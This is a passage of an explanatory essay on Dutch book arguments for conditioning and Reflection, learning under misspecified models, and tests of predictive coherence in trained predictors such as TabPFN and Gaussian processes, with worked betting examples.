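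Lewis's Dutch book can pass this test. Mahtani assumes that the agent becomes certain of e only if e is true, so the bettor can match the later bet to the conditional bet without knowing what e means. But the list must then also show what the agent's prices would be after learning each sentence. Mahtani leaves open whether the list should include these prices, because a bettor who had them could exploit the person who will forget the meatballs, whose beliefs seem reasonable. A rule that required conditioning only from agents that lose no evidence would avoid this problem, because it would not apply to someone who forgets.

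Rescorla objects that people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences. If the words had meant something else, the parties would have made a different bet. *Dutch Books and Logical Form* argues that Mahtani's test does not support some highly plausible requirements of coherence, and that it does not defeat van Fraassen's argument either. Rescorla's objection is especially strong if the question is whether an agent can be exploited. Delia owes the bettor money under the actual meaning of the bets, even if the same words could have meant something else.

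### A bettor who may misread the agent

Rescorla's explanation is that van Fraassen's bettor must know tonight whether Q is true. He calls this the credal access assumption, and denies that people generally have this access to one another's beliefs. Suppose the agent's probability rises to 0.9, but the bettor doesn't notice and makes no offer. If H is false, the agent wins $0.50 on the conditional bet and $0.24 on the bet on Q, a total of $0.74. If H is true, it loses $0.26 overall.

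Rescorla argues that people can be mistaken about their own beliefs, so a bettor who is allowed to know whatever the agent knows may still not know the agent's probability. For example, a defence attorney who is fairly sure that a client is guilty may convince himself that he thinks otherwise.

Some philosophers have argued that such mistakes alone make an agent exploitable. In Mahtani's example, Charlotte gives "London is a capital city" a probability of 0.75, but is only 80% sure that this is her probability. She will therefore sell for 80 pence a bet that pays £1 if her probability is 0.75. Anyone who can see her probabilities can buy the bet and make 20 pence. Rescorla discusses a similar bet and, following Sherrilyn Roush, compares it to a bet on a coin that has already landed tails, when only one party has seen the result. The informed party is sure to win, but the other has done nothing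 irrational.

#### Why the book against non-conditioners survives

Mistakes can also make Lewis's original book fail. In the barometer example, suppose the agent and the bettor both misread the barometer and become certain of e when e is false. The agent sells the unit bet on A for $0.60 as planned, but the conditional bet it bought earlier is void because e is false. It loses $0.10 on the side bet. If A is false, the agent keeps the $0.60 and finishes $0.50 ahead.

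Rescorla fixes this by making the second trade conditional on e as well. Whatever the two parties come to believe, the bettor offers to pay $0.60 for a bet on A that stands only if e is true. An agent certain of e finds the price fair, because it is sure the bet stands. An agent certain that e is false expects no money to change hands, so it has no reason to refuse.

- If e is true, the agent has bought the conditional bet for $0.80 and sold it for $0.60. It makes 10 cents on the side bet, so it loses 10 cents overall.
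- If e is false, both conditional bets are void and the agent loses 10 cents on the side bet.

The bettor makes the same offer in every case, so it doesn't need to know what the agent now believes, but it must know the agent's rule in advance.

The same change does not work for van Fraassen's book. The bettor would have to offer the agent, for $0.90, a bet on H that stands only if Q is true. An agent that is certain of e gives A the same probability whether or not it conditions on e, but an agent whose probability for H is 0.9 need not be certain that its probability is 0.9. It may therefore give H a different probability given Q and turn down the bet.

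Rescorla proves that, once mistakes of this kind are allowed for, no bettor can guarantee a profit from an agent that conditions and whose present prices are probabilities, even if the agent violates Reflection. He concludes that Lewis's argument does not extend to Reflection, but leaves open whether it succeeds as an argument for conditioning.

#### Whether the bettor needs to detect anything

Rescorla assumes that the agent accepts a bet exactly when its current probabilities make the bet acceptable. In the drug example, this gives the bettor a way around the access problem. Instead of trying to find out whether Q is true, the bettor can leave open an offer to sell the agent a unit bet on H for $0.90 tonight:

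- If the agent's probability is exactly 0.9, it buys the bet and completes the Dutch book, losing 16 cents.
- If its probability is lower, it refuses, but it has already lost 16 cents on the bet on Q.
- If its probability is higher, it buys the bet and wins at most 10 cents, so it still loses at least 6 cents overall.

With other numbers, the bettor might first need to test the agent by offering to both buy and sell a tiny bet on H at $0.90. Only an agent whose probability for H is exactly 0.9 would accept both offers.

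Rescorla's theorem does not apply to the drugged agent, because the drug changes its probability without evidence, which is not conditioning. The theorem does apply to an agent that fears being drugged but will in fact condition. Rescorla counts that agent's loss as sure only if it occurs in every outcome the agent cannot rule out. An agent unsure of its own probabilities might not rule out that its probability will be 0.9 and that it will fail to take the bettor's offer. If H were then false, the agent would gain 74 cents, so its loss would not be sure.

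Rescorla grants, for the sake of argument, that van Fraassen's Dutch book may work against an agent that has perfect access to its own probabilities and rules out any error about them. He doubts this matters, because no such agents exist. He has people in mind, whose degrees of belief are private and hard to measure. An agent that posts its prices comes closer to meeting these conditions. If Q means that tonight's posted price for H will be $0.90, both parties can read the price and see whether Q is true. An opponent who can query a copy of a trained model may have similar access to its answers.

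## Conditioning within a wrong model

The bettors so far have profited from a conflict among the agent's own prices, such as one between today's price for a conditional bet and tomorrow's price for the same bet. An agent whose prices do not conflict can still have a poor model of the world. Its model is misspecified if it leaves out the true hypothesis, or if it gives wrong probabilities for the evidence under the hypotheses it includes. An agent that conditions within such a model is safe from a sure loss but may lose money steadily.

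### A fair coin and four wrong options

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give the example of a fair coin and an agent whose model allows only four chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent starts by treating these as equally likely, its price for a unit bet on heads is their average, about $0.51. This is close to the correct price of $0.50, but the evidence will move the agent's price further away from it.

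A long run of tosses will contain about as many heads as tails. Under the option 0.6, the probability of a head followed by a tail is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Under 0.3 it is 0.21, and under the other two it is lower. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the evidence favours 0.6 over 0.3 by (0.24/0.21)⁵⁰, or nearly 800 to 1. The agent's price therefore settles at $0.60, and a bettor who sells the agent bets on heads at that price makes an average of 10 cents per bet.

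Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, an agent that keeps conditioning on independent observations concentrates its beliefs on the options closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over data from the true source, of the logarithm of the data's true probability divided by the probability the option gives it. If two options are equally close, the agent may never settle. With only 0.25 and 0.75 to choose from when the true probability is 0.5, it swings forever between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* describes classification problems in which beliefs fail even to concentrate near the closest option.

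No bettor can guarantee a profit from the coin agent, because its prices are probabilities and it conditions. The next thousand tosses could all land heads. The agent has no reason to expect a loss either. As *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) points out, a learner with a misspecified model expects her own beliefs to meet the martingale condition, because she doesn't question the model, but an outsider who uses all the information correctly expects them to violate it. The coin agent expects its price to end, on average, where it began, at about $0.51, while someone who knows that the coin is fair expects it to end at $0.60.

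#### Coherence and accuracy

Pettigrew proves a theorem about accuracy that matches his theorem about bets. One measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a probability and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. By this measure and many others, if today's probabilities are not a weighted average of the later ones, some alternative set of probabilities is more accurate in total whatever happens.

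For example, an agent described earlier priced A at $0.55 today and would price it at $0.60 after learning e and $0.58 after learning not-e. If it raised today's price to $0.56 and lowered the later prices to $0.59 and $0.57, its total squared error would fall slightly in all four combinations of A and e being true or false. If both are true, the error falls from 0.3625 to 0.3617.

When today's probabilities are a weighted average of the later ones, no alternative is more accurate in every case, but one may still be more accurate on average. The coin agent's probability of 0.6 for heads has a squared error of 0.16 if the coin lands heads and 0.36 if it lands tails, while a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 either way. If the coin is fair, the agent's error averages 0.26, slightly worse than 0.25. Coherence rules out only probabilities that are sure to be less accurate than some alternative.

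### An agent that misjudges its evidence

The bettor who sells bets on heads for $0.60 needs to know something about the coin to expect a profit. If its chance of heads were 0.9, the bettor would lose an average of 30 cents on each bet. Catonini and Lanzani show that an agent with the wrong probabilities for its evidence can be worse off than the coin agent, because a bettor can expect to profit from it whichever hypothesis is true.

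Their framework has a finite set of states, such as rain or no rain on Saturday. It also has a set of contingencies, which are the situations the agent may reach as it learns, such as seeing the barometer fall. Given each state, every contingency has an objective probability, but the states themselves have none. The bettor may offer one bet in each contingency, and its payoff can depend only on the state. The agent accepts any bet whose expected payoff is positive under its current probabilities.

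Catonini and Lanzani call a set of bets a deterministic Dutch book if the agent can never gain from it overall and will lose in at least one case. This is close to the usual meaning of "Dutch book". They use "Dutch book" on its own for a wider class, in which the agent's total expected payoff is not positive in any state and is negative in at least one. "Expected-loss book" is a clearer name for the wider class, since the agent may still gain on a particular occasion.

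The barometer provides an example. One of the earlier agents gives rain a probability of 0.6 if the barometer falls and 0.5 if it doesn't, thinks these equally likely, and conditions. By its probabilities, the barometer falls before 55% of rainy Saturdays and 44% of dry ones. Suppose the true figures are 73% and 22%, as the table in Section 1 implies. The agent is right that a fall is a sign of rain, but it thinks the barometer much less reliable than it is. The bettor can make one of two trades:

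- If the barometer falls, buy a unit bet on rain from the agent for $0.60.
- If it doesn't fall, sell the agent a unit bet on rain for $0.50.

The table shows the agent's results, with the true probability of each contingency in brackets.

| | Barometer falls | Barometer doesn't fall | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | –$0.40 (73%) | +$0.50 (27%) | –$0.15 |
| No rain | +$0.60 (22%) | –$0.50 (78%) | –$0.26 |

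The agent expects to break even on these trades, but on average it loses whether or not it rains on Saturday, so the bettor doesn't need to predict the weather.

Disclosing the plan would not protect this agent. If the bettor improves each price by 2 cents, the agent calculates that the whole plan is worth 2 cents to it and accepts. Maher's driver could foresee a loss and decline the first bet, but an agent with a misspecified model can examine every bet in advance and still expect to gain, as Catonini and Lanzani note.

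### When a bettor can guarantee a profit

Catonini and Lanzani's first theorem is that an agent is safe from a deterministic Dutch book, which guarantees a loss, if and only if it follows Bayes' rule from its previous belief wherever possible. Bayes' rule is the formula for conditioning when the agent has a probability for the evidence under each state, called a likelihood. The likelihoods can be wrong, so by this theorem the barometer agent is safe from a deterministic Dutch book.

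The proof uses a third condition, that each belief be a weighted average of the beliefs the agent might have next. Any beliefs that meet this condition could have come from Bayes' rule with some set of likelihoods. The likelihood of an observation under a state is the observation's weight times the state's probability after the observation, divided by the state's probability before it. For a falling barometer and rain, this is 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or about 0.55, which matches the agent's figure of 55%.

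If a belief is not such an average, the bettor can sell the agent a package of bets now and buy it back for less later, as in Pettigrew's proof. Catonini and Lanzani find the package with Farkas's lemma, a result about linear inequalities.

Conversely, an agent that follows Bayes' rule behaves as if it were conditioning a single joint distribution over states and observations. By the earlier result for conditioning, a bettor who can bet on both the state and the evidence cannot exploit such an agent, so neither can a bettor who can bet only on the state.

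The theorem assumes that the agent never gives positive probability to a state its evidence has ruled out. An agent that did would buy a bet that was certain to lose.

### When a bettor can expect a profit in every state

Catonini and Lanzani illustrate their second theorem with Larry, who wants to see the New Year's fireworks. The city has not announced whether they will be at the square, the marina or the park. Each place has its own bus line. The buses come in that order at equal intervals, and Larry takes the first one that arrives. Wherever the fireworks are, he is equally likely to end up at each of the three places.

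If Larry arrives at the wrong place, he regrets not having left home earlier. He then thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the previous bus would have taken him to the fireworks and a 1/4 chance that they are at the remaining place. The bettor offers him a bet that pays 9 if the previous bus would have taken him there and costs him 10 if not. Larry values the bet at 3/4 × 9 − 1/4 × 10 = 4.25 and accepts.

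Suppose the fireworks are at the square:

- If Larry takes the bus to the square, he sees the fireworks and makes no bet.
- If he takes the bus to the marina, he thinks the previous bus, to the square, was the right one. He wins 9.
- If he takes the bus to the park, he thinks the previous bus, to the marina, was the right one. He loses 10.

His expected result is (0 + 9 – 10)/3 = –1/3. By symmetry, it is the same if the fireworks are at the marina or the park.

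The bettor could not turn this into a certain loss by also betting with Larry before the bus comes. Any bet Larry accepted then would have to pay him if the fireworks were at some particular place. If he arrived there and saw them, he would know he had won and would not trade the winnings away. But suppose the bus never goes to the right place, and Larry initially gives the marina a probability of 2/3. If he will later think the two remaining places equally likely, his price for a unit bet on the marina must fall from about $0.67 to either $0.50 or zero. The bettor can sell Larry the bet before he leaves and buy it back at the lower price when he arrives.

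If Larry understood the buses, no single set of prior probabilities could lead him to accept all three bets. If he found no fireworks at the marina, he would learn only that they were at the square or the park. To accept the bet at the marina, he would have to think the square more probable than the park. At the park, he would have to think the marina more probable than the square, and at the square, he would have to think the park more probable than the marina. These requirements form a cycle, like the preferences in a money pump.

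The second theorem generalises this example. No bettor has an expected-loss book against the agent if and only if all the agent's beliefs follow from a single lexicographic prior by Bayes' rule with the true likelihoods. A lexicographic prior is an ordered list of priors. The agent uses the first one that gives its evidence a positive probability. For example, Larry might start out certain that the fireworks are at the square and, if he finds none there, switch to a second prior that gives both the marina and the park positive probability.

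With a single ordinary prior, such an agent is safe because every bet it accepts has a positive expected payoff in the contingency where it accepts it. The average over all contingencies is therefore positive too. When the likelihoods are true, this average equals the average of the agent's expected payoffs under each state, weighted by the prior, so at least one of those expected payoffs must be positive. For a longer list of priors, Catonini and Lanzani apply the argument to each in turn.

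For the converse, they work out the prior the agent would have needed by dividing its odds between two states in a contingency by the ratio of the true likelihoods. The barometer agent's price of $0.60 after a fall implies a 31% prior probability of rain, but its price of $0.50 otherwise implies 74%. Larry's beliefs at the marina imply that the square is three times as probable as the park, but his beliefs at the other two places together imply that it is one-ninth as probable. Whenever such comparisons disagree, the bettor can set the stakes so that, under each state, the agent's expected loss in one contingency is at least as large as its expected gain in another.

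The theorem doesn't rule out losses from a bad prior. If Larry understood the buses but was nearly sure, for no good reason, that the fireworks were at the park, he would lose heavily to someone who knew they were at the square. But he would win if they were at the park, so a bettor could be sure of beating him only by knowing more than he did about the fireworks.

### From an expected loss to an almost certain one

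Larry's expected loss of 1/3 is small compared with the 9 or 10 he can win or lose in an evening. Over 100 independent evenings of the same bets, he would expect to lose about 33 in total but would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of being ahead. After 10,000 evenings, he would almost certainly be behind.

Catonini and Lanzani suggest that a large population can replace repetition. Suppose 300,000 people with Larry's beliefs set out from different stops at different times, and about a third of them reach each place. Wherever the fireworks are, one third make no bet, another third win 9 each, and the rest lose 10 each, so together they lose about 100,000.

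This reading requires members of the population to reach different contingencies in roughly the proportions that the true state implies. If all 300,000 took the same bus, they would all make the same bet, and the bettor might have to pay out 2.7 million. The reading fits when people receive separate evidence about a shared question, but not when they all respond to the same news.

A population can also lose because its members have different priors. Suppose many people each own a barometer and know exactly how reliable it is, but half of them start with a 31% probability of rain and half with 74%. The bettor makes everyone the two offers in the barometer example. If the barometer falls, only the first half will sell a bet on rain for $0.60, because the others think it is worth $0.90. If it does not fall, only the second half will buy one for $0.50, because the first half think it is worth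 $0.14. The bettor therefore profits on average whether or not it rains, even though everyone conditions with the true likelihoods. *Superconditioning* similarly characterises common priors by a kind of coherence between distinct sets of possible later beliefs.

The loss in this case shows that people who disagree and don't pool what they know can be exploited as a group. It doesn't show that any member has reasoned badly, much as the loss suffered by Christensen's married couple doesn't show that either spouse has. When everyone shares the same wrong likelihoods, as in Larry's city, each member can also expect to lose.

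#### A wrong model that leads to the right answer

More evidence may not reveal the error. In another of Catonini and Lanzani's examples, a startup is either good or bad, and its founders watch whether it meets a series of milestones. In the long run, good startups meet two-thirds of them and bad ones a third. The founders know this but treat the milestones as independent, when success tends to follow success and failure to follow failure. With enough milestones, they will become sure of the startup's true type. The share of milestones they meet will also match their model, although founders who counted streaks would find more than the model predicts.

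In the meantime, they misread short sequences. Suppose they start out 50% sure that the startup is good, and it meets the first and fourth milestones but misses the two in between. They return to 50%, but the true likelihoods would give 57%, because the second failure adds less information than they think. After four successes, they are 94% sure but should be only 87% sure.

Suppose ownership is worth $667,000 if the startup is good and $333,000 if it is bad. A venture capitalist makes two offers:

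- After the mixed sequence, to buy the startup for $510,000. The founders think it worth $500,000 and sell.
- After four successes, to lend on terms that save the founders $10,000 but give the lender half the ownership if the startup turns out to be bad. The founders think this unlikely and accept.

On average, good startups lose about $3,700 from these offers and bad ones lose about $1,000. These averages include the many startups that receive neither offer. The investor profits from both types without knowing what proportion of startups are good. Good startups lose money by selling too cheaply after a mixed record, and bad ones lose it by borrowing after a lucky start.

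### How accurate the bettor has to be

Lewis's bettor only has to know the agent's prices and update rule. The bettor in an expected-loss book must also know how probable each contingency is under each state. Catonini and Lanzani prove that approximate knowledge of these probabilities is enough, as long as the bettor's error is small compared with the agent's.

Larry's bets pay him 9 or cost him 10. If the fireworks are at the square and he is more than 10/9 times as likely to reach the marina as the park, he gains on average. A bettor who is unsure about the buses can raise Larry's possible loss from 10 to 26. Larry still accepts, because he values the new bet at 3/4 × 9 − 1/4 × 26 = 0.25. He now loses on average unless he is at least 26/9 (nearly three) times as likely to reach the place where he wins as the place where he loses. By choosing the stakes carefully, the bettor can tolerate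 an error of almost a factor of three in this ratio. If Larry's beliefs were closer to the truth, the bettor would have less room for error.

The existence of such bets doesn't show which side has the better model. Catonini and Lanzani compare their theorem with a 1994 result by Morris, which says that two traders who agree on the probabilities of the states can find a trade from which both expect to gain if and only if they disagree about the likelihoods. The barometer agent and its bettor each think the other is making a mistake, and who is right depends only on the true frequencies. Catonini and Lanzani suggest that a bettor who doesn't know the agent's beliefs could find out by trial and error which bets the agent will accept. Learning from the results whether those bets are profitable may take much longer. Distinguishing Larry's average loss from bad luck would take about 2,000 evenings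 of his original bets.

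## How much a bettor can extract from a trained predictor

Catonini and Lanzani's agents have likelihoods that one could write down and compare with the true ones, but most trained predictors do not. A program that estimates house values from a table of past sales may consist of several hundred decision trees, and its developer updates it by adding new sales to the table and retraining it. It has no explicit prior to condition and no price for a bet on "A and e", so nobody can check its new betting prices against an old conditional probability.

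Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, test such predictors using only their own predictions and updates. For the house-price program, the test would go as follows:

1. Record the current forecast for some target, such as the price of one particular house.
2. Take descriptions of some other houses and draw a price for each at random from the program's own forecasts.
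3. Update the program on these simulated sales as if they were real, and record its new forecast for the target.
4. Return to the original program, repeat with fresh draws, and average the new forecasts.

The program has predictive coherence, for this target and this kind of update, if the average of its possible updated forecasts matches its current forecast. This is the martingale condition applied to a whole probability distribution. The agent in the running example fails this test because its price for A is $0.55 today, but its possible prices tomorrow average $0.45.

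The simulated data must come from the predictor itself, since real data might shift its forecasts simply because it was wrong about the world. An agent that conditions passes the test however bad its model is, so the agent that came to price heads on a fair coin at $0.60 would pass. A pass also covers only the target, starting data and update that were tested. For example, a program might pass with ten new sales and fail with a thousand.

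### What the test leaves out

Predictive coherence is a weaker requirement than conditioning because its test includes no bets on "A and e". The rule that gives $0.60 and $0.50 and the rule that ignores the evidence therefore both pass the test, but a bettor who can trade "A and e" at the agent's price can exploit them.

If a predictor quotes no such price, the bettor has little else to use. The bettor could construct one by multiplying the agent's price for e by its later price for A, which gives 0.5 × $0.60 = $0.30. But the conditional price of A given e would then equal the later price, whatever the update rule. The same method prices "A and not-e" at $0.15. These two prices add up to $0.45, so the only remaining conflict is with today's price of $0.55 for A, which the test already detects.

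### The greatest sure loss

Earlier sections measured the bettor's profit per unit bet. That is a poor guide to the bettor's total profit, because the agent trades any quantity at its posted prices. Reason and colleagues therefore give the agent a limited amount of money and ask what fraction of it a bettor can be certain of winning.

Suppose the agent in the running example starts with $11. The bettor makes three trades:

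- Today, the bettor sells the agent ten unit bets on A for $5.50.
- Also today, the bettor pays the agent $4.50 for a promise to pay whatever ten unit bets on A cost tomorrow. The agent thinks it equally likely that this will be $6 or $3, so it finds the price fair.
- Tomorrow, the agent pays the $6 or $3 it promised. The bettor spends the same sum on ten unit bets on A from the agent.

The agent has $10 after today's trades and still has $10 after tomorrow's. It owns ten unit bets on A and owes ten, so these cancel whether or not A is true. It has lost $1, or 1/11 of its money, in every outcome.

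A condition called bounded liability limits the bettor to trading ten bets. At every stage, the agent's money must cover the largest possible payments on all the bets it has sold, without counting any bets it holds. After the last trade, the agent has exactly $10 and may owe $10. With eleven bets, it would have $9.90 and might owe $11. Under a looser condition that let the agent set the bets it holds against identical bets it has sold, the bettor could trade 15 and win $1.50.

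Now let the agent start with $1, let α be the number of unit bets, and let Δ be the gap between today's price and the average of tomorrow's prices. After the trades, the agent has 1 – αΔ and may owe α. Bounded liability requires 1 – αΔ ≥ α, so α can be at most 1/(1 + Δ). The sure loss is αΔ, which is then

Δ/(1 + Δ).

When a forecast has more than two possible outcomes, the bettor chooses the contract with the largest gap. If the contract can pay anything from nothing to $1, that gap is the total variation distance, D, between today's forecast and the average of tomorrow's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to the same event. The greatest sure loss with these trades is D/(1 + D). In the running example D is 0.10, so the loss is 0.10/1.10 = 1/11. D can be at most 1, in which case the bettor is certain of only half the agent's money.

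Reason and colleagues prove that no other plan does better if the bettor trades contracts on the target on either day and contracts on the evidence today. Let L be the sure loss of an agent that starts with $1, and let f be its outcome-dependent net payoff from today's contracts on the target.

1. The agent pays for f according to today's forecast, but its later forecasts give f a different average value. All its other trades are fair by the probabilities used to calculate that average. Its average loss therefore equals the difference between the two values of f, and L cannot be larger than this average.
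2. The difference is at most D times the range of f, meaning the highest value of f minus the lowest.
3. Let s be the most that the agent could owe on today's contracts on the target. After tomorrow's trades, it must have enough money to cover s as well as anything it could owe on tomorrow's contracts. It therefore finishes with at least s + f. But it can never finish with more than 1 – L, so the highest value of f is at most 1 – L – s. The lowest value is at least –s, so the range of f is at most 1 – L.
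4. Combining these gives L ≤ D × (1 – L), or L ≤ D/(1 + D).

The fraction depends on what the bettor's profit is divided by. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) divides the guaranteed profit by the total stake, so its figures are not comparable with these.

To use this Dutch book against a trained predictor, a bettor must know which way its forecasts will move on average. A bettor with a copy of the predictor and its update procedure could find out by running the same simulation.

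### The incoherence ratio

D is hard to estimate because each simulated update may require retraining the predictor, so a tester can run only a limited number. Random variation in the average of those updates then tends to make the estimate of D too large, even for a coherent predictor.

Reason and colleagues instead describe each forecast by a list of numbers. When the target is a category, these are the probabilities of the categories. When it is a quantity such as a price, they are 256 numbers that summarise the shape of the distribution. Each simulated update shifts the list, and the incoherence ratio, Ψ, compares the average shift with the variation around it:

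Ψ = |average shift|² / average of |shift – average shift|².

In the running example, the price of A rises by 5 cents or falls by 25. The average shift is a fall of 10 cents, and each possible shift is 15 cents away from this average, so Ψ = 0.10²/0.15² = 0.44. (Including the price of not-A doubles both parts of the fraction and leaves the ratio unchanged.)

The table compares the rules from earlier sections. Today's price for A is $0.55 throughout, and each observation has a probability of 0.5.

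| Price of A after e and after not-e | D | Greatest sure loss | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.30 (conditioning) | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 (ignoring the evidence) | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.10 | 9.1% | 0.44 |
| 0.60 and 0.58 | 0.04 | 3.8% | 16 |

The last rule loses less money than the one above it but has a much higher ratio, because its price rises by nearly the same amount whatever the agent learns. If the price went to $0.60 in both cases, Ψ would be infinite. Ψ therefore measures how much of an agent's change of mind was predictable but does not by itself determine what a bettor could win.

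Random noise in the update procedure also lowers Ψ. If the noise averages to zero for each possible observation, it makes the shifts vary more but doesn't change D or the bettor's sure profit. Reason and colleagues give a version of the ratio that excludes this noise, but it requires running the update twice on each simulated dataset.

### Testing for coherence by betting

An estimate of Ψ is rarely exactly zero, even for a coherent predictor. To test whether a predictor is exactly coherent, Reason and colleagues also use bets, which a statistician makes with imaginary money against the hypothesis that it is coherent.

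The statistician starts with $1. Before each simulated update, they bet that the forecast will move in the direction of its average movement so far, risking at most half of their money. If the predictor is coherent, every bet is fair, and a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The statistician can therefore reject coherence on reaching $20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a coherent predictor, without fixing the number of updates in advance.

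Against the agent in the running example, the statistician soon learns to bet that the price of A will fall. At the largest permitted stake, the statistician's money grows by 8.8% each time e is false and shrinks by 1.8% each time e is true, reaching $20 after about 90 updates. The rule that gives $0.60 and $0.58 has a far higher Ψ, but its average shift is only 4 cents, so reaching $20 against it takes more than 200 updates. A small average shift may therefore escape detection, so failure to reject a predictor does not show that it is coherent.

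### A controlled experiment

The first experiment in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. A Gaussian process can be conditioned exactly on observed points, but this becomes slow with large datasets, so a sparse Gaussian process summarises the data with a smaller number of "inducing points".

Reason and colleagues drew 20 curves from a Gaussian process and made ten prediction tasks from each. The predictors saw 24 points on a curve, then eight more. One version of the sparse process kept the same inducing points when it updated, and the other chose them again from all 32 observations. Both versions began with the same forecasts. In the table, "error" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact process after the update.

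| Inducing points | Ψ if kept | Ψ if chosen again | Error if kept | Error if chosen again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.124 | 1.16 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 14 | 0.066 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 18 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 24 | 0.012 | 0.000005 | 0.005 | 0.0000002 |

More inducing points make both versions more coherent. When there are only a few, choosing them again represents the new data better at the expense of the old, so the forecasts shift predictably. With 14 inducing points, the version that chooses them again has about seven times the incoherence ratio of the other but is more accurate after the update. A high ratio means that today's forecast differs from the average of tomorrow's forecasts, but either could be the less accurate one.

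The betting test never rejected the exact Gaussian process. Within 1,000 updates, in 40% of tasks it rejected the version that kept 22 inducing points, and in 99% it rejected a neural network trained on curves from the same process, although both predictors had a Ψ of 0.013. As with the two rules for A, predictors with the same Ψ can have average shifts of different sizes.

### Predictors for tables of data

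The second experiment used eight real datasets, including ones on concrete strength, Californian house prices, credit applications and heart disease. Each predictor trained on up to 1,000 rows and then updated on a quarter as many simulated rows. For most predictors, Reason and colleagues repeated this 500 times on each of ten random splits of the data. The table gives the median Ψ for numerical targets and for categorical targets.

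| Predictor | How it predicts | Quantities | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian models | Condition on the data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Laplace approximation | Uses a bell curve around the best-fitting parameters | – | 0.004 |
| Logistic regression | Uses the best-fitting parameters alone | – | 0.007 |
| TabPFN | Reads the table with a pretrained neural network | 0.10–0.12 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Nearest neighbours | Averages the most similar rows | 0.47 | 0.88 |
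| BART | Averages sets of decision trees drawn at random | 0.71 | – |
| CatBoost | Adds up many small decision trees | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Whether a predictor is Bayesian is a poor guide to how coherent it is. BART is a Bayesian model, but its ratio is close to CatBoost's. Ordinary logistic regression ignores uncertainty about its parameters, yet it is about as coherent as the Laplace approximation. This may be because refitting it to data simulated from its best-fitting parameters should, on average, give nearly the same parameters.

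BART's high ratio comes mostly from how it is computed. It draws its sets of trees one after another, and each resembles the last. On the concrete and California data, 100 draws give only about as much information as two independent ones. When Reason and colleagues reran BART on the original data with new random numbers, the squared discrepancy was at least as large as the one an update produced. The result therefore shows that this implementation, which a bettor would face, is incoherent at these settings, but it does not show that the underlying statistical model is incoherent.

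Ψ also varies between datasets, from 0.008 to 0.12 for kernel ridge regression. The ranking of the predictors is much more stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.88 between datasets of the same type. Ψ is therefore more useful for comparing predictors on one problem than for setting a single limit on acceptable incoherence.

#### TabPFN

TabPFN is a neural network trained on a very large number of artificial tables. It takes a whole table as input when it makes a prediction, so it updates on new rows without changing its parameters. Its training rewards forecasts that approximate conditioning on average over the artificial tables, but does not guarantee coherent forecasts for any particular table.

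Reason and colleagues ran TabPFN with and without the software that prepares its input. One of these two variants had the lowest log loss on seven of the eight datasets. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Yet on every dataset with categories, TabPFN's Ψ was at least ten times that of the Laplace approximation, which was more coherent but usually less accurate. On German credit data, the software raised Ψ from 0.07 to 0.43 and barely changed the log loss. Someone who trades against a deployed system faces the whole pipeline, so testing the network alone could be misleading.

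The evidence that TabPFN is incoherent comes from the estimates of Ψ, which are all more than three standard errors above zero. The betting test never rejected coherence for TabPFN. But TabPFN is slow, so Reason and colleagues ran the test on only one split of each dataset, for 128 updates. They roughly calculated that rejection would have taken between 127 and 585 updates.

Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, looked for a similar departure over a longer run. They gave TabPFN 100 data points and had it generate 1,000 more, adding each to its input before drawing the next. At intervals, they measured the difference between its current forecast and the average of its possible next forecasts. If these differences shrink fast enough, their sum levels off, which guarantees that the forecasts converge. The sum kept growing, but Ng and colleagues caution that the differences late in the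 run were too small to distinguish from rounding errors.

Although TabPFN breaks the martingale condition, its simulated futures gave useful measures of uncertainty. Ng and colleagues used them to construct regions that should contain the true parameters of a statistical model 95% of the time. Across 16 problems with quantities as targets, the regions contained the parameters between 90% and 100% of the time. When the targets were categories, the range was wider, from 78% to 100%.

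#### Approximate Bayesian networks

Researchers also try to apply conditioning to the parameters of a neural network. Exact conditioning is impractical with so many parameters, so they use approximations. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested four common ones, including the Laplace approximation, on artificial data and image classification. The resulting networks updated inconsistently, lost information about old data when data arrived in stages, and violated predictive coherence.

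The Laplace approximation did much better in the tabular experiment, where it approximated logistic regression, a far simpler model. An approximation's coherence seems to depend heavily on the model it approximates.

### When incoherence changes a decision

Incoherence can harm a predictor's owner even if nobody bets against it. In active learning, a predictor helps choose which data to collect next, often by picking the data expected to reduce its uncertainty most. One way to score a possible observation is to subtract the average uncertainty after the update from the uncertainty of today's forecast. Another is to compute the mutual information between the observation and the target, which replaces today's forecast in that subtraction with the average later forecast. For a coherent predictor these two forecasts are the same, so the scores agree.

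For the agent whose price for A rises from $0.55 to either $0.60 or $0.58, the barometer provides 0.017 bits of information by the first score but 0.0003 bits by the second. The later price hardly depends on the barometer reading, so most of the first score comes from counting the predictable rise in the price as information.

Reason and colleagues studied the effect in a model they could calculate exactly. They compared exact conditioning with a mean-field approximation, which treats the model's parameters as independent of one another. Each version started with 25 data points and chose another 100. With the first score, the approximation chose worse data than random selection would have. Its average log loss was 0.270 higher than with data chosen by exact conditioning, compared with 0.156 higher for random selection. With the second score, it was only 0.008 higher. The predictor was the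 same in all three cases, so the scoring rule caused the higher loss.

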